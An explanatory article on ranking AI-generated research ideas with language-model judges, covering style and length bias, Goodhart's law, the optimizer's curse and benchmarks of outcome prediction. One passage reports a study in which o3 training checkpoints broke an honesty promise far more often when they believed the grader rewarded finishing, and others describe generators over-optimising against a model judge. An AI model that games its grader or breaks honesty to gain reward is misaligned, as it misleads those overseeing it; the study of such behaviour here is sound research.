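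With 400 matches for each version, the difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points. With only 100 each, the margin would be about 14, and the difference would be barely enough to rule out that style had no effect.

If the rewrites gain nothing, the test may have been too weak to detect a bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked this by telling three reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. The reviewers then clearly favoured the native-sounding versions, so the rewrites were different enough to reveal a style bias. A tournament designer can run the same check by adding one sentence to the judge's prompt.

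#### Reduce every idea to a template

A model can rewrite every idea under the same headings, such as hypothesis, mechanism, experiment, and the result that would refute the hypothesis, with a limit of perhaps 150 words. The judge then ranks the rewritten versions. If an idea falls from second place to twentieth, either its presentation had raised its rank or the rewrite left out something important. An expert can usually tell which by reading both versions.

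*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) rewrote ideas as two fields, purpose and mechanism, and had six models judge the novelty of the ideas one at a time. On a mixed set of human and AI ideas, the rewriting did not significantly change four models' scores on a measure of accuracy, but it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 6 points out of 100 and GPT-5.4's by 8.

The judges were unreliable even when all the ideas shared a format. Some changes to the prompt reversed more than two-thirds of their pairwise verdicts. A designer should therefore run the template test with at least two wordings of the judge's prompt, to see how much of the change in verdicts comes from the template rather than the wording.

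The template can also become a permanent part of the system. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write ideas that suit an individual researcher's taste. Before scoring an idea, the system rewrites it to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score. GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system's ideas to those from a version trained without this step in 45 of 76 pairs. This result is encouraging but could be due to chance, and Gu and colleagues say they still need to test how well the rewriting preserves content.

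#### Plant a fatal flaw

The rewriting test shows whether style can decide a match between equally good ideas, but a designer also needs to know whether style can outweigh a real difference in merit. In the wheat example, a flawed version of D's plan could put every plant in a chamber with warm nights. Without plants kept at normal night temperatures for comparison, the experiment couldn't show how warm nights affect wheat.

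The designer writes four versions of the proposal: sound and plain, sound and polished, flawed and plain, and flawed and polished. An expert confirms that the flaw is fatal and that the versions otherwise differ only in style. The most informative match is between the sound, plain version and the flawed, polished one. If the judge often prefers the flawed version in that match but rejects it when both versions are plain, the polish is hiding the flaw. If the judge misses the flaw in both matches, it can't assess the experiment well enough, and removing the polish won't help.

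The flaws should vary in how hard they are to spot. A judge can spot a missing control group from the plan alone, but needs knowledge of the field to recognize that a drug can't reach the right tissue. It may catch all of the first kind and few of the second.

#### Rank by length alone

The designer can run this test on the existing verdicts by sorting the ideas by word count and comparing that order with the tournament's ranking. If the ten longest ideas in a pool of 30 include eight of the judge's top ten, far more than the three or so expected by chance, length is closely tied to winning.

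Length also serves as a baseline when checking a judge against experts. Among similarly rated systems in *Ideation Arena*, always picking the longer proposal would have matched the experts' choice on overall quality about 56% of the time. A judge that matched 58% of their choices on the same pairs would have added very little beyond length.

If longer ideas win much more often, the judge may be biased toward length, or the longer ideas may be better. To find out, the designer can shorten the longest winners without removing content, lengthen some short losers without adding any, and replay those matches.

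## How selecting and rewriting for a high rating affects merit

A judge's preference for long or confident proposals does little harm when it decides one match between two middling ideas. It can do more in a full tournament, which selects the idea the judge likes most from the whole pool, and refinement then produces more ideas like that one. Both steps raise ratings but may raise merit much less.

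### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the phrase's origin, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each bank tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the targeted measures. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on a few observations rather than a deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a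 good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law. Each can occur in an idea tournament:

- Regressional: the rating tracks merit imperfectly, so the winner probably owes part of its rating to something else, such as luck or polish.
- Causal: a feature goes along with merit but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.
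- Extremal: selection goes so far that the usual relationship between rating and merit no longer holds.
- Adversarial: the generator works out what the judge rewards and supplies it.

The regressional kind occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler described it in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overstatement is 1.54.

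The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. It is therefore overestimated, on average, by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages zero. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ widely in value. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their figures for this case, but the pattern held. Disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share errors. For example, if a judge overrates every explanation based on plant clocks by the same amount, that doesn't affect which clock explanation wins.

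Despite the optimizer's curse, the top-rated idea is still the best choice if all the ratings are equally uncertain, though it is probably not as good as its rating suggests. If some ratings are less certain than others, a lower-rated idea can be the better choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward the average, and to pull the noisier ones further. Suppose that with unlimited matches, the ratings in a pool would have a standard deviation of 100 points around 1,200. An idea rated 1,400 after five even matches then shrinks to about 1,259, while one rated 1,340 after 50 even matches shrinks only to about 1,313 and ranks higher. Ben-Haim points out that the remedy depends on knowing how values and errors are distributed, which is often unknown. The remedy also corrects only for luck in the matches, not for bias in the judge.

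### What the winner of 100 ideas is worth

A simple model shows how much merit a tournament's winner can be expected to have. Suppose rating and merit are jointly normal with a correlation of r. This means that both follow a bell curve, and that an idea rated one standard deviation above the pool's average has, on average, a merit r standard deviations above it. The top rating among n ideas behaves like the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, E(n), so:

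expected merit of the winner = r × E(n)

For 100 ideas, E(n) is 2.51.

| Ideas in the pool | Expected top rating, in standard deviations | Winner's expected merit if r = 0.3 | Winner's expected merit if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

An idea with a merit 0.75 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 77% of the pool, and one at 1.50 is better than about 93%. These merits are averages, and a single winner can be much worse. With 100 ideas, the winner has about a 22% chance of being below average in merit if r is 0.3, and about a 4% chance if r is 0.6.

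The table also shows that a better judge raises expected merit more than a bigger pool does. Ten ideas and a correlation of 0.6 give an expected merit of 0.92. With a correlation of 0.3, matching that would take nearly 600 ideas.

Suppose the rating has a correlation of 0.3 with merit and 0.6 with presentation, and that merit and presentation are unrelated. The winner of 100 ideas will then be 0.75 standard deviations above average in merit and 1.50 above average in presentation. A larger pool raises both figures, but the second remains twice the first.

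If a template removed all differences in presentation, the correlation between rating and merit would rise from 0.3 to 0.375, and the winner's expected merit would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. The gain is modest because 55% of the variation in these ratings comes from neither merit nor presentation.

### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

Studies of judges usually report pairwise accuracy, and the same model connects it to the correlation. For two ideas picked at random, the difference in rating and the difference in merit are also jointly normal with correlation r. The ranking is right when both differences have the same sign, which happens with probability:

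accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53.2%, 0.3 gives 59.7%, 0.6 gives 70.5% and 0.9 gives 85.6%. The correlation for a given accuracy is r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

For example, a ranking that put two ideas in the right order 53.3% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.10 with merit, and the best-rated of 100 ideas would be only 0.26 standard deviations above average. The Stanford judge agreed with reviewers at that rate, but its tournament was not necessarily this weak, because reviewers' opinions are only a noisy guide to merit and a full ranking can be more accurate than a single verdict.

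The conversion also assumes random pairs. The same judge will be more accurate on a test that uses only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and less accurate on pairs near the top of a ranking. If the correlation is 0.6 in the whole pool, it is only about 0.29 among the top-rated tenth, because those ideas differ much less in rating.

### Where the normal model breaks down

In the normal model, stricter selection always helps at least a little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that whether this holds depends on how often the measure is very wrong. They treat a measure as the true goal plus an error and study how the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options changes as selection gets stricter.

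With normal errors, this correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly. With exponential errors, which produce large mistakes more often, and a goal that has an upper limit, the goal eventually stops improving, and further selection neither helps nor harms. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge mistakes are fairly common and the correlation among the top options can become negative. The top places then go to options with enormous errors, and stricter selection makes the outcome worse.

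El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for such thick-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. An idea tournament often picks one idea in a hundred with a correlation far below both of these values, so it would fail badly if the judge's errors were thick-tailed.

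It is hard to know whether a few write-ups mislead the judge far more than the rest, because any one pool contains few extreme cases. Most write-ups probably mislead a judge slightly, but one with an invented result that the judge can't check might win nearly every match. Capping the ratings wouldn't help, since the order of the ideas would stay the same.

Most of these results also assume that errors are unrelated to merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption the possible harm has no limit, because the worst options may have the most extreme errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without it. In research ideas, errors could easily be related to merit, because vague claims are harder to check, as in Li and Chen's comparison, and leave a judge more room to overrate an idea.

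Merit can also have a thick tail. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest and the judge gives them at least some credit for it, an extreme rating is more likely to reflect real merit. The normal model is probably a fair guide for picking from a fixed pool of 100 ideas, but a much worse one for a system that writes thousands of ideas and keeps rewriting the highest-rated ones.

### Refinement changes what the judge reads

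Selection is limited to what the generator has already written, so a winner can be no better presented than the best-presented of those ideas, whereas refinement can improve the presentation beyond that limit.

Suppose a model writes ten versions of idea D and the judge picks one, using the same weights as before for merit (0.3) and presentation (0.6). Rewording a proposal is easy and finding a better experiment is hard, so the versions vary a lot in presentation (standard deviation 0.5) and little in merit (standard deviation 0.1). The average gain in each quality is proportional to its weight multiplied by its variance among the versions. This product is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 for merit and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for presentation, or 50 times as much. If nothing else affects the verdict, the chosen version gains about 0.77 standard deviations in presentation and 0.015 in merit. After five rounds,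 D would be about 3.8 standard deviations better presented, well beyond the best-presented of 100 ordinary ideas, and its merit would have risen by less than 0.1.

The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that refinement improves merit when the new versions really differ in merit. They are more likely to differ if the system adds information, such as a paper that contradicts one of D's assumptions. Co-Scientist's Evolution agent has tools for adding information. In tests by Gottweis and colleagues, it raised precision on the science questions in GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%. These questions have known answers, so better style can't explain the gain. The agent also raised the average quality score of research hypotheses from 4.7 to 5.6, but a model assigned those scores, so they could reflect either merit or presentation.

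Feeding the judge's reasons back to the generator spreads these changes through the whole pool. Suppose the judge picks D over A because D includes a comparison group of plants at normal night temperatures and gives exact settings for the chambers. The system adds both points to its critique, and in the next round every proposal has a comparison group and exact settings. The comparison groups make the experiments better, but the generator has made up some of the settings.

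Neither feature now distinguishes the ideas, so something else decides later matches, perhaps a confident estimate of how much yield breeders could recover. The critique passes on that preference too. After several rounds, the proposals satisfy every preference that rewriting alone can satisfy. The proposed experiments may be better designed, but the evidence that warm nights disturb the plant's clock has not changed.

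### Co-Scientist's rising ratings

Google's main evidence that longer runs produce better ideas comes from 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, that people had entered into Co-Scientist by early February 2025. Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten periods. For the ideas written in each period, they recorded the highest Elo rating and the average of the ten highest, then averaged each figure over all the goals. Both rose from the first period to the last. The pattern was the same on the 15 harder goals written by experts, and the researchers saw no sign that the ratings were levelling off.

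They read this as a significant improvement in quality and suggest that more computing could bring further gains. They also point out that the system doesn't optimise the Elo rating directly and the rise comes from its feedback loops. But those loops rewrite the ideas that win and pass on the reasons for winning, so they optimise the rating indirectly.

In a related test, the system refined the experts' best guesses. The ratings of these guesses also rose and eventually overtook those of the system's own ideas. Gottweis and colleagues call this finding preliminary and repeat that the ratings are not based on an independent ground truth. They also want future evaluations to go beyond ranking systems.

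With 203 goals, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the rise. Better ideas are a plausible one, since the system keeps reviewing its ideas and searching the literature. But the curve would look much the same if some or all of the rise had other causes:

- *The judge's taste.* Later ideas come from a generator that has read summaries of what wins. They may suit the judge better without being better science.
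- *More relatives of the leaders.* Later periods contain more ideas derived from the top-ranked ones. If an early period has one excellent idea and a late one has ten close variants of it, the average of the top ten rises even if no variant improves on the original. The highest rating can rise too, because the luckiest of ten equally good ideas will usually have a higher rating than a single one.
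- *Match scheduling.* A newcomer may be as good as a leader rated 1,400, but it enters at 1,200. The leader should then win half of their matches, while the Elo formula expects it to win 76%. With K at 32, it loses about 8 points per match on average. Early leaders have had to face many such newcomers and the latest ideas only a few. On the other hand, the latest ideas have had less time to climb, which would lower their ratings. Counting the matches in each period would help show which effect is larger.
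- *The number of ideas.* The best of 100 equally rated ideas looks better than the best of 50, because luck has more chances. If ratings have a standard deviation of 80 points, the difference is about 20 points. The ten periods are of equal size, which removes this effect if they contain equal numbers of ideas, but not if they only cover equal amounts of time.

The data don't exclude the first three explanations. Four language models preferred Co-Scientist's answers to those of other systems, but they never compared early ideas with late ones, so their preference doesn't exclude these explanations either. The ratings also didn't level off, but if the judge rewards detail, they can keep rising for as long as the generator keeps adding it, even if merit stopped improving long before.

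Two comparisons would help separate the explanations. Experts could compare top ideas from the first and last periods of the same runs, with the periods hidden and all the ideas rewritten to one template. A run with the same match schedule but no feedback or rewriting would show how much of the rise comes from scheduling alone.

### Evidence from training against a model judge

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write plans for given research goals. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan against a checklist drawn from a published paper, and plans with higher grades received higher rewards. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, also graded plans during the run, but its grades did not affect the reward.

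The training judge's grades kept rising, and Claude's rose with them at first but began to diverge after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the weaker training judge to grade them too highly. The training judge's grades for efficient use of money and effort also improved, while Claude's declined. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100.

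Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared that version's plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons, so optimising against a model judge did produce plans that experts found better. The results for separate criteria were more mixed:

| Criterion | Experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
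| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless steps or complexity | 36.4% |

So the experts considered the plans less feasible than before, even at a stopping point chosen to avoid over-optimisation. A tournament that records only an overall winner would not show this decline.

The 120 steps can't be converted into a number of tournament rounds, because this training changed the model itself, while Co-Scientist changes only its prompts and its pool of ideas. Step 120 is also where two model judges' ratings diverged. The experts saw plans only from the start and from step 100, and nobody carried the plans out, so the study can't show when true quality stopped rising.

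In these examples the generator moves toward what the judge prefers, though not necessarily on purpose. According to the 2022 paper on scaling laws, the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a scoring model deliberately, but later ones might. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They define reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

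To measure it, they trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also more often followed the grader's preferred coding style when it conflicted with that of users or developers. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the versions' choices changed little over the run.

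Højmark and colleagues didn't test research ideas, and safety training may reduce the effect in released models. Still, an idea tournament with feedback gives its generator a written account of what the judge rewards, which a reward-seeking model would use. A designer can adapt the method by running the generator twice on the same evidence, once with an invented critique that praises bold claims and once with an invented critique that praises caution. If the generator states more confidence after the first critique than after the second, it is adjusting its claims to fit what the judge appears to reward.

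### Remedies and what they cost

#### A held-out judge

The setup used by Goel and colleagues is easy to copy. A second judge, preferably a model from another company, regularly compares a sample of early and late ideas, and its verdicts and reasons never reach the generator. If the tournament's ratings keep rising but this judge no longer prefers the later ideas, it is time to stop. If it still prefers them, that is weaker evidence for continuing, because both judges may favor the same kind of polish.

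The extra verdicts cost little, but many are needed. In the study of research plans, a jury of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (Cohen's kappa was 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two hundred matches between early and late ideas give a win rate with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The judge also must not be used to develop the system. If a designer tries 20 versions and keeps the one this judge rates highest, the system has been selected for high ratings from this judge too. Goel and colleagues add that a group training a leading model may have no stronger model to use, so human experts would have to do the checking.

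A held-out judge can also re-rank the finalists in fresh matches. Their new ratings won't include the luck that got them into the final, which removes much of the optimizer's curse.

#### A limit on rounds

Limiting each idea to two or three rewrites requires no setup and saves computation, but it gives up any real improvement that further rewrites would have brought. The loss will be small if the early rewrites fix mistakes and the later ones mostly add polish, though this order isn't guaranteed. Without a held-out judge or experts to assess the rewrites, any choice of limit is a guess.

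#### Evidence from outside the tournament

The strongest protection is to rank ideas on something that no write-up can change. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model only proposes hypotheses, in the form of equations or small simulations. A program fits each hypothesis to experimental data and gives more weight to those that explain the data better. It chooses the next experiment where the current hypotheses' predictions differ most, and if even the best hypothesis predicts badly, it prompts the language model for new ones. A persuasive explanation can't increase a hypothesis's weight, because the explanation isn't used in scoring.

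In a test on simulated enzyme reactions, the system recovered a standard rate law almost exactly from 15 experiments. On another reaction, it arrived at the wrong formula and missed the accuracy threshold, which a competing method met. Data therefore show how far off a hypothesis is but don't guarantee the right answer.

This approach works only for hypotheses that make measurable predictions, and real experiments cost far more than simulated ones. But a cheap partial test may be enough to improve a ranking. For example, idea D predicts that leaf pores open at the wrong hours after warm nights. The plant scientists could check this on a few potted plants before booking the chambers, and they would learn more about D than they would from another hundred matches.

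#### Diversity

Refinement tends to fill the top of a ranking with variants of a few early winners. A system can counter this by keeping the original versions, continuing to generate unrelated ideas, and limiting how many finalists come from one group of related ideas. The same problem arises in Murphy's system when it discards hypotheses to save computation. He warns that a discarded hypothesis may be useful later, and recommends keeping a varied collection even when the data strongly favour a single hypothesis.

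Selecting from different groups of ideas means that some matches and experiments go to ideas the judge considers weaker, but with a weak judge this sacrifices little merit. Suppose a laboratory can test five of 100 ideas, the rating has a correlation of 0.3 with merit, and the experiments reveal which of the five is best. If the ideas' merits are independent, the best of the five top-rated ideas should be about 1.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.75 for the top-rated idea alone. If the 100 ideas form five equally good groups of 20, testing the top-rated idea from each group also gives about 1.7. But if the five top-rated ideas are near-copies of one another, testing all five is little better than testing one, because they succeed or fail together.

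## Checking the ranking against answers already known

A designer can test a tournament in an afternoon by running it on items whose answers are already known, such as exam questions, reviewed papers or finished experiments. If the items that turned out well don't finish near the top, there is little reason to trust the ranking on open questions. A good result is harder to interpret, because the judge may already have known the answers, and old questions may be easier to judge than untested ideas.

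### Exam questions

Google checked Co-Scientist's ranking against the known answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The system treated each question as a research goal, wrote several answers and rated them in its tournament. The researchers grouped all the answers into bands 50 Elo points wide and calculated the share of correct answers in each band. Accuracy tended to rise with the rating.

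That pattern could appear even if the ratings were useless for choosing between answers to the same question, because the high bands might contain mostly answers to easy questions. The researchers therefore added a reference line showing how easy the questions in each band were. Gemini 2.0, the model underlying the system, answered every question 32 times on its own, and the line shows its average success rate on the questions with answers in each band. If the system's accuracy climbs faster than the reference line, question difficulty can't explain the whole rise.

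The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This figure depends on the quality of both the answers and the ranking. Suppose a system writes two answers to each question, and each is correct 70% of the time, independently of the other. Picking at random would give a correct answer 70% of the time. If the correct answer gets the higher rating in 64% of the pairs where only one is correct, picking the top-rated answer raises this to 76%. A perfect rating would raise it to 91%. A score in the high seventies can therefore come from a weak ranking of good answers. Comparing it with the accuracy of a random pick from the same pool would show how much the ranking adds.

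Gottweis and colleagues reported an AUC for Co-Scientist's reviews. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two correct answers score 8 and 5 and two incorrect ones score 6 and 3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

On GPQA, the reviews favoured the correct answer in about 64 of every 100 pairs without a search tool (AUC 0.643) and 65 with one (AUC 0.651). The meta-review also helped only modestly. Its larger gain was on the researchers' own dataset, where the AUC was still below 0.6.

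Search had a much larger effect on the reviews' average correctness score for published ideas, raising it from 7.4 to 8.46 out of 10. These ideas were all known to be correct, so a reviewer that had only become more generous to every idea would produce the same rise. A test must also include wrong ideas to distinguish better judgement from leniency.

GPQA questions have settled answers. A capable model can often work them out, and it may have seen the questions, which have been online since 2023. Reasoning alone cannot settle a research question such as whether warm nights disturb the wheat plant's clock. An exam like GPQA is therefore useful mainly for catching a poor judge or a faulty rating program before anyone spends more on testing.

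### Review scores

Si and colleagues checked their ranker on pairs of ICLR submissions, one accepted and one rejected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. These items are at least research ideas, but the recorded answer is the reviewers' judgement. ICLR's reviewers read finished papers, with results and comparisons, and may reject a good idea because the experiments are thin or the text is confusing. The model was given only a proposal reconstructed from each paper, so the test measured how well it could predict other readers' decisions about a different document. If the model and the reviewers were both biased towards impressive mathematics, its accuracy would go up.

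Such proposals also benefit from hindsight. A finished paper describes the version of a method its authors kept after dropping whatever failed, while the ideas in a tournament haven't been through that process.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the three judges whose training data could have included the 2024 ICLR decisions, which raises another doubt. ICLR published the decisions in January 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data runs to April of that year. The training data for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which did worse, ends in 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may simply have been the best judge. It barely beat guessing on the study's own ideas, which were new, though noisier reviews of untested ideas could also account for much of that drop.

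### Finding the published hypothesis

A test closer to a tournament gives a model several hypotheses for the same question and checks whether it picks the published one. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, ran this test on 1,323 papers from 12 fields. For each paper, the benchmark includes a summary of earlier work, the research question, the published hypothesis and 15 alternatives counted as incorrect. Random guessing would select the published hypothesis 6.25% of the time.

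GPT-5 read all 16 hypotheses in one prompt and listed the five most plausible in order. It put the published one first for 16.6% of papers. The researchers also used seven smaller open-weight models to score the hypotheses without asking them for a judgment. Each model read the background, the question and one hypothesis. A program recorded how likely each successive token of the hypothesis was according to the model, then averaged these values to get the score. This method put the published hypothesis first for about 33% of papers, twice GPT-5's rate.

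The study's highest figure, 53.1%, comes from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Rajwal and colleagues point out that this figure is the best of 14 combinations of model and scoring formula, picked after they had seen the results. With the standard formula, which is based on ordinary probabilities, the seven models ranged from 27.8% to 36.8%.

The study also converts its rankings into pairwise comparisons, where GPT-5 scores below the 50% expected by chance, at 37.4%, because of how the comparisons are counted. GPT-5 named only five hypotheses, and the published frequencies reproduce 37.4% exactly if the right hypothesis loses all 15 of its comparisons whenever GPT-5 left it out. A random list of five would score 27% under that rule. Treating the unlisted hypotheses as tied with one another gives GPT-5 about 57%, which is better than chance but below the 69% to 74% for ordinary probabilities.

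Replacing a judge with probability scoring would be premature. GPT-5 had to sort 16 hypotheses in a single prompt, which is harder than comparing two, and the study tried only one prompt. The probability scores may also reflect wording. Rajwal and colleagues note that experts wrote the published hypotheses, which may therefore be more fluent than the alternatives. The success of a one-billion-parameter model makes this explanation more plausible, since such a small model knows little science. A simple control would be to score the hypotheses again without the background and the question. If the published hypotheses still came first, the models would be responding to how those hypotheses are written.

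GPT-5's results in earth science also suggest that the alternatives differ from the published hypothesis in more than merit. GPT-5 included the published hypothesis in its top five for 18.5% of about a hundred papers, whereas random lists would include it for 31%, so something about the alternatives evidently led GPT-5 to rank them higher.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the small models' success because the papers appeared in 2024 or later, and the training data for the two Llamas, the most successful models, ends in December 2023.

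Even without these problems, probability scoring would suit some tournaments poorly. A model assigns higher probability to text that resembles its training data, so a surprising hypothesis starts at a disadvantage. In the wheat example, the method would probably favour A, the textbook explanation, over D. The benchmark also rewards finding the hypothesis that researchers pursued, though an untested alternative could also be true.

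A single case with Co-Scientist avoids some of these weaknesses. A group of microbiologists had worked out, but not yet published, how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave the system a little background and asked for an explanation. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces of DNA use the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. The judge can't have had access to the unpublished paper. But estimating a success rate would require many such questions, including the ones on which the system failed.

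### Which of two AI methods works better

An idea's outcome when tested is a better check on the ranking than its reviews or publication, because it doesn't depend on what anyone liked. AI research is a convenient source of outcomes, since its papers compare methods on shared benchmarks.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared. The winner of each pair was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. A language model summarised each method without its results. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. Students checked the pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

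GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right, even with a tool that searched for and summarised related papers. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but they had the model judge every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if it picked the better method both times. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25% under that rule. With half credit for each pair where the verdict changed with the order, GPT-4.1's accuracy would be between 52% and 76%, depending on how often that happened. It could still be a poor judge, but the 51.9% figure doesn't show that it was guessing.

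Fine-tuning the same model on 6,000 older pairs greatly improved its accuracy, to 77.0%. Some of the gain may come from steadier verdicts, since the scoring rule lowers a judge's score when it changes its verdict. Training the model on its own written reasoning brought no gain. The search tool helped only when it summarised whole papers. In a test on 600 pairs, whole papers raised untrained GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42.0% to 53.0%, while abstracts lowered it to 38.8% and made the model favour older ideas.

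Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by having a language model propose features that might influence the trained system, such as mathematical complexity. Across 289 such features, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. It therefore relied on shortcuts to some extent, but still got most pairs right when they pointed to the loser. The level of detail in the descriptions had a smaller effect. The system was right 77.9% of the time when the winner had the more detailed description and 70.6% when the loser did.

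#### The comparison with experts

On 45 pairs of research ideas about language models, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the experts on 22 (48.9%). Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the experts' answer. With so few pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 or 15 points, and the gap of seven pairs could be due to chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' figure to 60.0%, but those experts were chosen by their results on the same pairs.

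The votes suggest that the task is very hard for people. Experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their group's majority 68.8% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward that majority.

#### Unpublished ideas

The most relevant test for idea tournaments used projects from a follow-up to the Stanford study. AI wrote half of the ideas and experts wrote the other half. Researchers had carried out the projects, but nothing about them was online. The system compared each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to beat, and was right in 63.6% of 33 pairs.

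That is 21 correct pairs, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. It is also unclear what accuracy to compare this with. If most of the new ideas failed to beat their baselines, a rule that always picked the baseline would have done well too, but Wen and colleagues don't report that rule's accuracy. The test also differs from a tournament, which compares new ideas with one another rather than with established methods.

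#### A larger dataset and a harder test

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards in language technology. The task is to pick the method in each pair that scored higher on a particular benchmark. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right method in both orders of presentation, and the reported level for guessing is 25%. A trained model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the 869 test pairs, and GPT-5, without special training, was right on 61.1%.

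The training and test pairs contain different ideas but aren't separated by date, so both sets include old and recent methods, and GPT-5 may have read about many of the results. The researchers therefore built a second test from 705 pairs in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results published from 2024 on. On this test, GPT-5's score fell to 46.0%, and the model that had scored 77.1% fell to 45.7%. The best of the trained models reached 49.1%, which reduced the lead over GPT-5 from 16 points to about 3.

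The second test covers a different subject and period from the first, and it is also harder because it includes pairs with very close scores, which the first excluded. It's therefore unclear which difference caused the fall. Still, the fall shows that a judge trained on one field's outcomes needs a new test before anyone uses it in another. The best trained model did better on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, scoring 67.5%.

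| Test | What the model had to predict | Without special training | Best trained model | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | Which method wins on more benchmarks | GPT-4.1: 51.9% | 77.0% | 25% |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs | Which method scores higher on one benchmark | GPT-5: 61.1% | 77.1% | 25% |
| Mule and colleagues, 705 pairs from other fields | The same, with results from 2024 on | GPT-5: 46.0% | 49.1% | 25% |

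### Current models on new experiments

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ran new experiments instead of using published results. Three models proposed changes to working programs for eight machine-learning competitions and carried them out. Five models then predicted the new score for each of 269 ideas from the task, the current program and its score, and the proposed change and its code.

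Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, explaining 49% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 41% for Claude Fable 5.1, 38% for GPT-6 Astra, 18% for GLM-5.3 and 13% for Kimi K3. Explaining 49% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. By the earlier conversion, that gives Opus 5.5 a pairwise accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 62% for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 also correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and Kimi K3 did so for 69%.

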